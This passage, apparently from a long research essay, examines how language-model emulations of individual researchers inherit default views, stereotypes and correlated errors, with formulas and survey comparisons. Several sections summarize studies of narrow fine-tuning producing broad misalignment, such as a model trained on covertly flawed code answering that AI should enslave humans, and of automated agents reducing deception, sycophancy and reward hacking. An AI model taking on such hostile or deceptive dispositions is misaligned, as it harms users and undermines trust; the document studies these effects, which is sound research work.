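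Wu and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on each set of replies, in ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 96 everyday situations, each with six possible responses, one for each belief. The main test used the 60 situations that asked about something other than immediate reactions or feelings, such as coping or the causes of events. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time. This increase was about as large as the increase on questions about immediate reactions, which the training had covered.

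A general shift toward gloom or cheerfulness can't fully explain this. Among the three beliefs with the same tone, the models chose the trained one about half the time, compared with a third by chance. Adapters trained on emotionally neutral replies didn't reproduce the effect.

The belief also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. When factual questions had an added "I don't know" option, models trained to feel incapable put 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability on it as models trained to feel capable, counting only questions that both could answer. Only 4 of the 343 training replies for "incapable" contained "I don't know".

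The way the text was presented also affected how far the belief spread. In Llama 3.1 (8B), it spread by 22 points when the model learned the sentences as its own replies, by 16.5 when they appeared as another person's thoughts, and by 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Someone fine-tuning on a researcher's corpus might get more transfer by turning her papers into first-person answers to questions than by training on the papers as documents. This would also avoid the problem of abstracts giving the position away.

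Still, Llama 3.1 had mostly acquired a general tendency that it applied to every situation alike. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each response's score in a neutral context, the model's shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer clearly favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. In digital-twin terms, this resembles the person signal more than the person-by-item signal, which made up most of the stable differences between real people.

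### Narrow data, broad changes

The best-known case of such a spread involves malicious behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

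A control experiment helps explain the result. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same flawed code, but had the user ask for insecure code, for example to teach a class. This model didn't give the hostile answers. The researchers suggest that the models respond to the apparent intention behind the code. An assistant that secretly plants flaws is more likely to be malicious in other ways than one that supplies them for a lesson.

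The effect varies a lot with seemingly irrelevant details. For example, it was stronger when the test questions were formatted like the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost immediately, until its experiments controlled for response length. Betley and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from machine-written text. One study that trained models on incorrect human answers found broad misalignment, but also a lot of incoherence. A researcher's corpus is human writing, so training on it may produce a less coherent shift than the experiments with machine-written text suggest.

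The experiments most relevant to emulation concern opinions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with measured, academic answers that leaned either right or left and never mentioned parties or politicians. The resulting models also shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that training a model to support teams from one US region changed its political answers and made them less consistent.

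Putting five of the economics examples in a prompt moved GPT-4.1 in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less far. Graham and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies associations that the model already has. Fine-tuning may have had a larger effect partly because it used 200 examples. The right-leaning economics model also became more extreme on questions designed to draw out either hard-right or hard-left views, so the shift wasn't purely ideological. On a scale of extremity from 0 to 1, it rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right questions and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones.

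None of this shows that the new opinions are accurate. People with right-leaning views on economics tend to lean right on other subjects, but many don't, and Graham and colleagues had no real person to compare the model with. A free-market economist who wants shorter prison sentences could end up with an emulation that favours longer ones, in which case fine-tuning on her economics would have carried over many opinions, but mostly other people's.

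### Familiar types and rare combinations

One hypothesis that would reconcile these results is that fine-tuning carries a disposition to new topics when the model has already learned about that type of person in pre-training, and fails to when the person combines views that few people hold together. Pre-training data contains many villains, partisans and people with low self-esteem, but it may contain only one alignment researcher who distrusts inspection and wants strict licensing. In the toy theory, the model would find it easier to use a feature for a familiar type than one for her combination of views.

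In the experiment on core beliefs, training on "unlovable" raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" itself by only 9.5. Human clinicians also confused those two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs, so the model may have settled on a neighbouring type. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on the model's state before training.

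Experiments with prompts offer similar evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that every model it tested was worse at representing people with unexpected combinations of traits, especially in politics. Models told to take the less expected side tended to drift back to the usual stance of the person's demographic group. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) attributes such failures partly to training data full of ideologically consistent characters. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a model rejected a neurotic, disagreeable accountant as incoherent, although such people exist. These results make the hypothesis more plausible, but they don't show that fine-tuning has the same weakness.

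The difference may also come from the training data. The successful experiments used hundreds of examples that all expressed one disposition, while a real person's writing is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that replacing some of the training replies with replies expressing another belief weakened the intended belief more than replacing them with neutral ones. So a real person's outlook could fail to spread because their writing is inconsistent, rather than because the outlook is rare.

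The two groups of experiments also define success differently. Wu and Graham and their colleagues checked whether answers moved in an expected direction, while Ahn and colleagues checked whether they matched a particular person. A fine-tuned twin could have moved strongly toward some familiar type and still not matched that person. The hypothesis seems more likely than not to be partly right, but existing studies cannot distinguish it from these alternatives.

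### An experiment that would decide it

The hypothesis matters only where the corpus contains evidence of the unusual view. For example, our sceptic argues that someone outside the companies must hold developers to account, but she never mentions licences. The question is whether a fine-tuned model can infer that she probably supports licences when few sceptics in the training data do.

To find out, experimenters could train small models from scratch on text by invented authors. Among the authors who distrust inspection, 10% would favour licensing for AI in one version, 0.1% in another, and none in a third. In all three, authors who want outside accountability in other industries, such as aviation, would usually favour licences there, so every model could learn the general principle. The experimenters would then fine-tune each model on the same new author, who gives our sceptic's argument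 without mentioning licences, and ask it for that author's view on licensing.

It would be reasonable for support to fall somewhat as the combination gets rarer, because rare combinations are less likely. The experimenters would know the frequencies, so they could calculate roughly how much decline the evidence justifies. If support fell much further than that, the hypothesis would be right. If the models still favoured licensing when no earlier author had held both views, fine-tuning would be carrying over her reasons and not just the type of author she is. Giving other copies of the models the same text in a prompt would show whether any failure is specific to fine-tuning.

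Small models may reason too poorly for the result to apply to large ones, so a second experiment would need real researchers. Several dozen of them could answer the same questions on subjects they had never written about. For each researcher, the experimenters would fine-tune one copy of a strong model on her writing and give another copy the same writing in a prompt. Outside readers would mark the questions on which her writing implies an answer, and the survey would show which of those answers are unusual for people who share her other views. On the marked questions, the hypothesis predicts that fine-tuning will do at least as well as the prompt when her answer is the usual one, and will pull the emulation toward the wrong answer when it isn't.

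## Which default fills the gap

An emulation with no personal evidence on a topic could fall back on any of several views, which can differ widely. Our sceptic, for example, argues in her papers that inspecting networks will fail and that someone outside the companies must hold developers to account. The table lists five possible defaults on whether governments should license AI developers, with invented scores from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour). The average among her colleagues is still 40.

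| Default | Answer the emulation would give | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the general population | Dangerous products need licences, and AI is one of them | 75 |
| Stereotype of her camp | Sceptics distrust official safety schemes, so she opposes this one | 17 |
| Most common view in the field's texts | Licensing is worth trying, though enforcement will be hard | 52 |
| Nearest famous figure | The position of the best-known critic of inspection, here a demand for something close to a ban | 95 |
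| The Assistant | Licensing has costs and benefits, and a light, flexible scheme seems reasonable | 60 |

If the emulation falls back on the general population, it will answer like an emulation of someone outside the field, such as a dentist. If it falls back on the stereotype, all emulated sceptics will oppose licensing and emulated optimists about inspection will probably support it. If it uses the most common view in the field's texts, both camps will give the same answer. If it uses a famous figure's view, it will also adopt that person's unusual opinions, including ones that most of his allies reject. If the default is the Assistant, the answer will match what the chatbot recommends when asked the same question directly.

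In a small field these defaults can overlap, because one prolific writer may have produced much of the text on a subject and also be the person most associated with a camp.

### Why the texts can differ from the experts

The researchers who write most have the most influence on a model's picture of the field, and we can work out how far this moves the average. Suppose each researcher holds a view v on licensing and has written n words about it. If every word counts equally, then

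text average = μ + r × (SD of n / mean of n) × τ,

where μ is the average researcher's view, τ is the spread of views, and r is the correlation between how much researchers write on the topic and how strongly they support licensing. When a few people write most of the text, the standard deviation of n can easily be twice its mean. With τ = 20 and r = 0.3, the text average is 12 points above the researchers' average, which gives the 52 in the table.

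If r is 0, unequal output does no harm. But people who want a policy usually have more reason to write about it than people who think it's a distraction. Journalists and campaigners write about the field too, and old papers stay online after their authors have changed their minds.

Experts can misjudge their own field for similar reasons. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. It focused on controversies where researchers might be wrong about what their colleagues believe, for example because of social media or a few dominant voices.

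The texts aren't always misleading, though. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), language models answered as physicists and as philosophers of science, and their average agreement with 30 statements differed from the real groups' by only 8.4% and 8.9%. Both professions have written a great deal, whereas a model has much less text to draw on for a recent policy question in a field of a few hundred people. Even a perfect estimate of the field's average view would be wrong for a researcher who rejects that view.

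### What survey twins fell back on

The best measurements of a default come from Peng and colleagues, because they built three sets of twins for the same people, using the full survey record, 14 demographic facts, and no personal data. The full twins' answers differed on average by 0.132 from those of the demographic twins, 0.175 from those of the twins with no personal data, and 0.252 from those of the real people, where 1 is the full range of possible answers. They conclude that the full twins rely heavily on demographic stereotypes and stay too close to the underlying model.

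The order of these distances is weak evidence for that. The full record contains the 14 demographic facts, so even an ideal twin would be closer to the demographic version than to the version with no data. If the record revealed little about the question, the twin would also be further from the real person than from either version.

Twins with no personal data had an accuracy of 0.734, which put them 0.266 from the real people. The full twins' answers differed from theirs by 0.175. When an ideal predictor gets new information, its squared error falls by the square of the distance its answers move. If we treat these averages as root-mean-square distances, which is only roughly right, the full twins should have been about 0.20 from the real people, but they were 0.252 away. The demographic twins were 0.254 away. Adding nearly 500 answers about each person therefore changed the twins' answers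 by 0.132 but brought them only 0.002 closer to the real people. Some of this movement was random, because the model sampled its answers, but much of the rest must have been toward something other than the individual.

The twins' group averages also differed from the human averages, typically by about a third of the human standard deviation. A survey of ten people would estimate the average human answer about as accurately.

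Some of these errors had a consistent direction. The twins gave more pro-social answers than their humans, expressing more belief that people are fair and trustworthy and more willingness to pay taxes to improve everyone's health care. Their answers also favoured technology more, with greater acceptance of hiring by algorithm and lower ratings of how intrusive targeted advertising is. It is hard to guess how this would affect an answer about licensing AI developers. The twins' answers presented technology as a safe tool under human control, which suggests they would oppose licensing, but they also favoured government regulation of fees and surcharges more than people's answers did.

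The twins also answered too rationally. Their answers tended to reflect facts that their humans didn't know, and showed better quantitative intuition. They failed to reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding a third option changes which of two others people prefer. An emulated researcher could similarly give up a position that the original researcher still holds, if the model draws on a good objection that she never came across.

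One result suggests that the default changes with the question. A classic psychology experiment shows that people tend to keep whichever option is already selected for them. The twins showed this effect strongly in the classic experiment but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed, probably because the classic result is in the model's training data. The twins followed the literature where it had a well-known answer and behaved more like a well-informed reasoner elsewhere. An emulated researcher might likewise repeat the standard arguments on an old controversy and give the model's own best judgement on a new one.

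### How one known view becomes a package

Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared simulated people from 28 language models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. It measured constraint as the share of variation in answers to 52 questions that a single underlying dimension could explain. Constraint was substantially higher among the simulated people, and demographic traits accounted for much more of it than among real people. The models also overemphasized the main dimension and missed secondary patterns of disagreement.

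In the earlier example, such a model uses too high a value of ρ, the correlation between views on two topics. The true value of 0.3 put the sceptic at 28.7 on licensing, but a value of 0.6 puts her at about 17, the score for the stereotype in the table. The model would make the same mistake on whether companies should publish their models' weights or pause training, so it would infer a full set of a typical sceptic's opinions from a single known view. Scepticism about inspection combined with support for licences is a secondary pattern, and a model that misses such patterns can't represent her views.

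This failure differs from falling back on the field's consensus, which would make her too moderate at 40. The stereotype makes her more extreme than the evidence justifies. Both defaults remove what distinguishes her from other sceptics.

The problem persisted in late 2026. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of real Americans. In the simulated answers, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the human samples, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of the three on every measure.

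Part of this would happen even with perfect predictions, because a model that knows little about a person except their party can't vary its answers much for any other reason. The size of the gap between the parties is a clearer fault, since an ideal predictor would get it right on average. In the simulations, the average Democrat and the average Republican were 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as in reality. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks but up to about 67% in the models' answers, and larger models did no better.

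Bang and colleagues also tried stating where a simulated person departs from their party, for instance that they are more conservative on climate than most people who share their politics. This helped on the topics they named but not on others. GPT-6.1 Sol also applied each departure uniformly across questions on its topic. If emulated researchers behave similarly, listing our sceptic's unusual views in the prompt would correct the emulation on those subjects but leave the stereotype in place on all others.

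Researchers might be easier to predict from their camp than voters are from their party. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that constraint, the extent to which a person's views predict one another, is weak in most citizens and strong in the politically engaged, and researchers are engaged with their own field. But models exaggerate the links between experts' views too. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialisms and where they trained, and had the models answer questions from PhilPapers, a survey of the profession.

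The models made specialists in ancient philosophy 69 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, the real difference was 26 points. Among the 277, it was only 2 points, but that group had fewer than five such specialists. GPT-5.1 correctly linked philosophy of religion with belief in God, since 78% of its specialists accept theism. Stereotypes of a school can therefore be accurate, exaggerated or almost baseless. The models were given only a profile of each philosopher, and the philosopher's papers would presumably have corrected some of the errors.

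Stereotyping also occurs outside politics and philosophy. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) found that simulated people exaggerated the link between believing misinformation and sharing it, which they attribute partly to how the training data represents the subject. But stereotyping doesn't appear everywhere. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, a simulated person's assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers about moral dilemmas. Presumably a model stereotypes most where it has learned a strong association between the group and the question.

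### When a longer description makes people more alike

More detailed descriptions sometimes make simulated people more alike. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) began with descriptions that gave only age and gender, then added education, decision style, background and other details. They asked each simulated person the same questions about advertising, web design and lifestyle, and recorded the model's internal activity while it answered. In one 72-billion-parameter model, the average distance between two simulated people fell from 14.38 with the shortest descriptions to 5.90 with the richest.

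Length alone doesn't explain this, because the distances did not fall steadily when Bhattacharyya and colleagues expanded the same attributes into stories of more than 2,000 tokens. They think the attributes interfere with one another. Some combinations, such as education with gender, worked well, but adding political identity or income often made the simulation worse.

*The Chameleon's Limit* gave each simulated person 26 attributes, but the models mostly used the few that carry the strongest stereotypes. On personality questions, the models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them. Simulated people with a "high" level of a trait scored more than 6 standard deviations above those with a "low" level, when psychologists would call a difference of 2 huge. This could be how a long description leads to a stereotyped answer, with one or two attributes determining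 it and the rest having little effect.

Neither study shows that a larger corpus makes an emulated researcher more generic, because both assembled their people from lists of attributes and had no originals to compare them with. A researcher's papers contain arguments that bear on each other, unlike a list of unrelated facts such as her hobbies and income. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the full record also clearly improved the correlation with real people's answers, though the match remained weak. The more likely danger is the short biography that builders often put at the top of a prompt. "A Berkeley alignment researcher, sceptical of interpretability" carries strong associations. On topics the corpus doesn't cover, these might affect answers more than the four hundred pages below the biography.

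### The character that post-training selects

The Assistant differs from the other defaults because developers choose it deliberately. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training changes how probable each of the characters from pre-training is. For any reply in the training data, one can ask what sort of character would write it, and training on the reply makes that sort of character more likely. In Bayesian terms,

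P(character | training replies) ∝ P(training replies | character) × P(character).

If a model is trained on thousands of polite, careful and well-informed replies, it becomes very unlikely to write as a character who would reply differently. The character that remains is a fairly specific person, who also has traits that nobody trained for directly but that usually accompany the trained ones.

Two observations fit this account. When someone asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, why humans crave sugar, it writes about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as the human writers in its training data would. Researchers have also found features inside a model that activate when it processes text by sarcastic or flattering people, and strengthening those features makes the Assistant sarcastic or flattering. The Assistant thus seems to be built from the same parts as the model's other characters.

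This account leaves open what happens when a user asks a chatbot to be someone else. The model might switch to that person's character, or it might continue as the Assistant doing an impression of them, in which case it would fill any gaps with the Assistant's own sense of what is reasonable. The cautious answer about roundworms from Singer's chatbot looks like an impression, though one example isn't enough to be sure.

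The largest test of whether post-training changes how well models predict people uses Psych-201, a dataset of 26 million responses by about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability different models assigned to each participant's responses. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, nearly always did better than the chatbots built from them. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. But the gap has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5, even as the base models kept improving.

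The chatbots' most probable answers also matched people's choices less often, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the loss. Personal details such as age, education and questionnaire answers didn't make up the difference, since they changed the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. But the loss isn't inevitable, because Centaur, a model trained further on human choices in such experiments, got better at predicting people even on new tasks.

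Psych-201 shows that post-training makes models less like people, but it mostly covers choices in experiments and doesn't show which opinions the models move toward. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 244 models, and their comparisons suggest that post-training shifts the answers toward socially desirable traits. Peng and colleagues' twins erred in the same direction. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, so switching to another company's chatbot might not give an emulation a very different default. Zierahn and colleagues doubt that these questionnaires measure anything like human personality in a model, so this is weak evidence about opinions.

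Post-training may also strengthen stereotypes. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' experiment, richer descriptions reduced the distance between simulated people by about 35% in the raw version of the 72-billion-parameter model and by 59% in the chatbot version.

### The likely order for an alignment researcher

None of these studies emulated alignment researchers, so the following order is an inference. The most likely default is the stereotype of the researcher's camp, at least where the camp has a recognizable position. Models exaggerated group differences among both voters and philosophers, and a researcher's camp is usually obvious from their corpus. On licensing, our sceptic's emulation would then probably come out well below 40.

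On questions that don't divide the camps, such as how to design a particular experiment, the emulation would more likely give the most common view in the field's texts. The Assistant is the next default, and would probably matter most when a question resembles a request for advice or a moral judgement, such as whether to publish a dangerous result. Its place in the order is the least certain, because post-training has had a growing effect and could by now influence answers more than the field's texts do on many subjects.

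The nearest famous figure is harder to rank. A few people have written a large share of all text about alignment, so a model might give an obscure researcher the views of a famous one who uses some of the same terms. But no study above tests for this, and the result may look the same as the camp's stereotype. The general population ranks last, since hardly anyone outside the field writes about inspecting neural networks. It could rank higher on a subject the public discusses, like licensing.

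Testing this order requires questions on which the five defaults give different answers. Finding them would take a poll of the public, a survey of alignment researchers by camp, a count of the positions in the field's texts, the stated views of its best-known writers, and the chatbot's answers when it speaks as itself. Researchers could then see which default best predicts the emulations' answers on topics the personal data doesn't cover. Giving the same corpus to a raw text predictor and to the chatbot built from it would separate the Assistant's influence from the rest. The existing studies each lack something this test needs. Shi and Haupt studied experts but gave the models only short profiles, while Peng and colleagues had long personal records, but of ordinary survey participants.

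## What research loses when unusual views revert to consensus

When a researcher's personal data doesn't cover a topic, the emulation adopts a view that somebody else already holds, whichever default it uses. The argument that this harms research has three premises.

1. Part of a researcher's value lies in judgments that most of the field does not share.
2. Those judgments matter most on new problems.
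3. On new problems, an emulation tends to replace them with a default.

If all three are true, emulations lose some of their originals' value on the problems people most want them to solve.

In the early twentieth century, for example, many doctors took seriously the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, an American gastroenterologist, examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria, and most researchers concentrated on stomach acid instead. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in tissue samples. He and Barry Marshall spent years persuading a sceptical field that these bacteria cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for their work in 2005.

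An emulation of Warren built in 1978 would presumably have blamed acid for ulcers, but Warren might have too, because he hadn't yet seen the bacteria. A fairer test is to compare how each would have responded to the first slide that showed them. Earlier observers had seen similar bacteria and dismissed them as contamination, so an emulation that fell back on the usual response would have done the same.

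A researcher's value comes from skill as well as judgment. A mathematician with entirely conventional opinions may prove theorems that nobody else can, and an emulation might match that skill because the underlying model is good at mathematics. The argument here concerns only the value of making different choices from other researchers, such as which problem to attack, which result to distrust or when to give up on a method.

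Unusual judgments matter less on old problems because the field has had time to test them and adopt the ones that worked, and a model trained on the field's papers can reproduce those. On a new problem, nobody has tested them yet. This also makes it hard to verify that a researcher's unusual judgments are worth preserving, since someone who was right against her field once may be wrong about the next subject.

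The third premise is a matter of degree. Survey twins recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal, and GPT-5.1 transferred an AI researcher's thinking to a new topic in 2% of cases. A current model given a full set of papers might lose less.

### What a hundred emulations are worth

The loss grows when a lab runs many emulations together. Suppose emulations of N different researchers each estimate how likely an approach is to work, and the lab averages the estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two emulations have correlation c. The variance of the average error is then

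(N × s² + N(N − 1) × c × s²) / N² = s² × (1 + (N − 1)c) / N.

With M independent emulations it would be s²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent emulations that the group is worth:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)c).

| Correlation c | 10 emulations | 100 emulations | 1,000 emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
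| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between their errors, c, is 0.2, a hundred emulations are worth about 4.8 independent ones. If c is 0.8, they are worth about 1.25. However many the lab adds, the group is never worth more than 1/c independent emulations. Human researchers share errors too, because they read the same papers and often trained in the same places, so a fair comparison would measure how much emulation raises c above its value for the original researchers. The group does a little better if each emulation falls back on the stereotype of its camp. Two equal camps with a correlation of 0.8 inside each and none between them would be worth about 2.5 independent emulations.

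A lab can easily lower c without making the emulations' average more accurate. Suppose the emulations share an error with a standard deviation of 18 points, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 9. Then c is 0.8, and the average of 100 emulations is typically off by about 18.0 points. Sampling their answers more randomly could raise the independent part to 36 points, which lowers c to 0.2. The emulations would then appear to disagree in a healthy way, but their average would typically be off by about 18.4 points because they would still share the same error.

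Shared errors also make agreement weak evidence. Suppose ten emulations judge whether an approach will work, each is right 70% of the time, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all ten say yes, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 that the approach will work. Now suppose that on one question in ten they all repeat the same default answer, which is also right 70% of the time. Ten yeses then give odds of only about 3 to 1, because they are more likely to come from the default than from ten separate judgments. Seven yeses and three noes would give odds of about 30 to 1, since a shared default can't produce a split. Real defaults rarely produce complete agreement, but a lab should still be suspicious when its emulated researchers all agree about something new.

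### How similar models' ideas are

Nobody seems to have measured c for emulated researchers, but studies of ordinary chatbots suggest it could be high. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and gave 100 of them repeatedly to a range of models. They measured the similarity of pairs of answers by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Even with settings meant to encourage variety, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different companies' models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver.

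Two answers can be similar because both are good, so these figures can't serve as c. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined mistakes by more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Building each emulation on a different company's model would therefore help less than one might hope.

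Language models also produce repetitive research ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model produce about 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language processing. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 per topic remained. Human experts rated the model's selected ideas as more novel than those of other experts, so an individual idea can look original even when the collection is narrow. That model dates from 2024 and was not imitating anyone. Giving each emulation a different corpus should add variety, at least on topics the corpora cover.

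### Why a field might want people to disagree

Besides producing estimates that can be averaged, a group of researchers searches for approaches that work, and in that search one success can matter more than the average result. Philip Kitcher pointed out in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community may do better if some members work on an approach that every member considers less promising.

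An example with invented numbers shows why. Approach A has at most a 60% chance of solving a problem, and approach B at most a 30% chance. The first ten researchers on an approach bring its chance of success to half the maximum, and every further ten halve the remaining gap. If a hundred researchers all choose A, the chance of success is about 60%. If half of them choose B and the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is about 70%. But researchers who each want to work on the approach more likely to succeed will all choose A. Kitcher argued that a less noble motive, the desire for credit, can fix this, because someone who succeeds with the neglected approach shares the credit with fewer people.

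His model assumes that scientists know the odds and what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) relaxed these assumptions in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* and got the opposite result under some conditions. Two years earlier, in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, they had proposed a different model, in which simulated scientists explored a grid. Each square represented an approach, and its height represented the approach's significance. "Followers" copied the best approach that others had tried nearby, while "mavericks" avoided anything already tried. The mavericks made much more progress, and adding a few to a population of followers helped the followers too.

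This result did not hold up well. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced it partly to errors in how the followers worked, and showed that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Johanna Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, built a revised model in which a mixture of explorers and followers does best, but only if scientists can move far enough from their current work and know enough about what others are doing.

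Kevin Zollman studied how a field can abandon a good idea too early, using the ulcer case as his example. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop the better treatment, and nobody then collects the data that would show the mistake. The group is more reliable if communication is limited, or if some scientists start with extreme beliefs and keep testing the unpopular treatment for longer. Combining the two is harmful because the disagreement then never ends. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard, such as when there are few scientists, small samples and little difference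 between the treatments.

Zollman's model is the most worrying for emulated researchers because a lab could easily lose both safeguards. The lab's emulations might share every result at once, and on new topics they might lack the stubborn beliefs that kept their originals working on unpopular ideas. Rosenstock and colleagues still found Zollman's effect when there were few researchers and the results were ambiguous, as in early work on a new alignment problem.

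Kitcher's model is more reassuring. A lab that runs a hundred emulations can assign fifty of them to approach B whether or not they believe in it. This would work much better than it does with human researchers, who may do poor work on a project they consider hopeless. But someone must first think of approach B, and someone must judge that it deserves fifty researchers when many other unpopular ideas don't.

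### When the consensus is good enough

Most views that contradict a field's consensus are wrong. If one in twenty is right, and either the researcher or the field must be correct whenever they disagree, an emulation that gives the field's view will be right in nineteen of twenty disagreements. A lab that wants the best answer to a single question should therefore usually prefer the consensus view, even though it misrepresents the researcher. Shrinkage lowered total error for the same reason.

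The calculation changes if the lab can test ideas before relying on them. Suppose each of the twenty views takes a month to test, and the correct one saves the field five years. Testing them all takes 20 months and saves 60. An emulation that never proposes any of them would be right more often but less useful. This holds only if mistakes do little harm. If a lab releases a dangerous AI system because one contrarian considered it safe, the harm could outweigh the benefits of many discoveries.

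Speed may matter more than variety, and Wentworth counted speed among the advantages of simulated researchers. In the example based on Kitcher's model, ten human researchers who all work on approach A have a 30% chance of success. A hundred emulations on the same approach would double that to 60%, which is the limit for approach A however many emulations work on it. Spreading them over both approaches would add only 10 percentage points. So the emulations could provide most of the available benefit without holding any unusual views.

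### Research with a score to improve

The most relevant evidence for the opposing case comes from an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and imitated nobody in particular. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. Their best methods closed much of the gap to a perfect score for some faults and less for others, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success.

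Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results, which the humans could not do, and because their best score came from about 150 attempts. In another experiment, thirty runs began from a researcher's proposal and thirty from whatever the agents chose. The two groups reached similar scores.

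The experiment shows that ordinary expert suggestions didn't help, but it provides little evidence about the value of unusual ones, because the human proposals were not very unusual. AI judges with web search rated how surprising each idea was, given the existing literature, on a scale from 1 to 100. The human ideas scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, slightly below the agents' winning methods, which scored 39 and 42. For deception, the best human and AI proposals shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The selection process may have favored conventional ideas, since each submission needed citations and had to satisfy a second expert that it was well grounded in earlier work.

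The agents converged on similar methods. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% followed the same approach from an earlier paper, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In one experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help), Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea. The team's methods were at first about as varied as an even mix of 3.7 method families, compared with 2.8 when all five agents began from one idea. That extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run the teams were down to about 1.3 families. These counts are converted from the study's entropy figures of 1.9, 1.5 and 0.4 bits. An emulation that starts from an unusual idea of the person it emulates could lose it just as quickly if it follows whatever works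 first.

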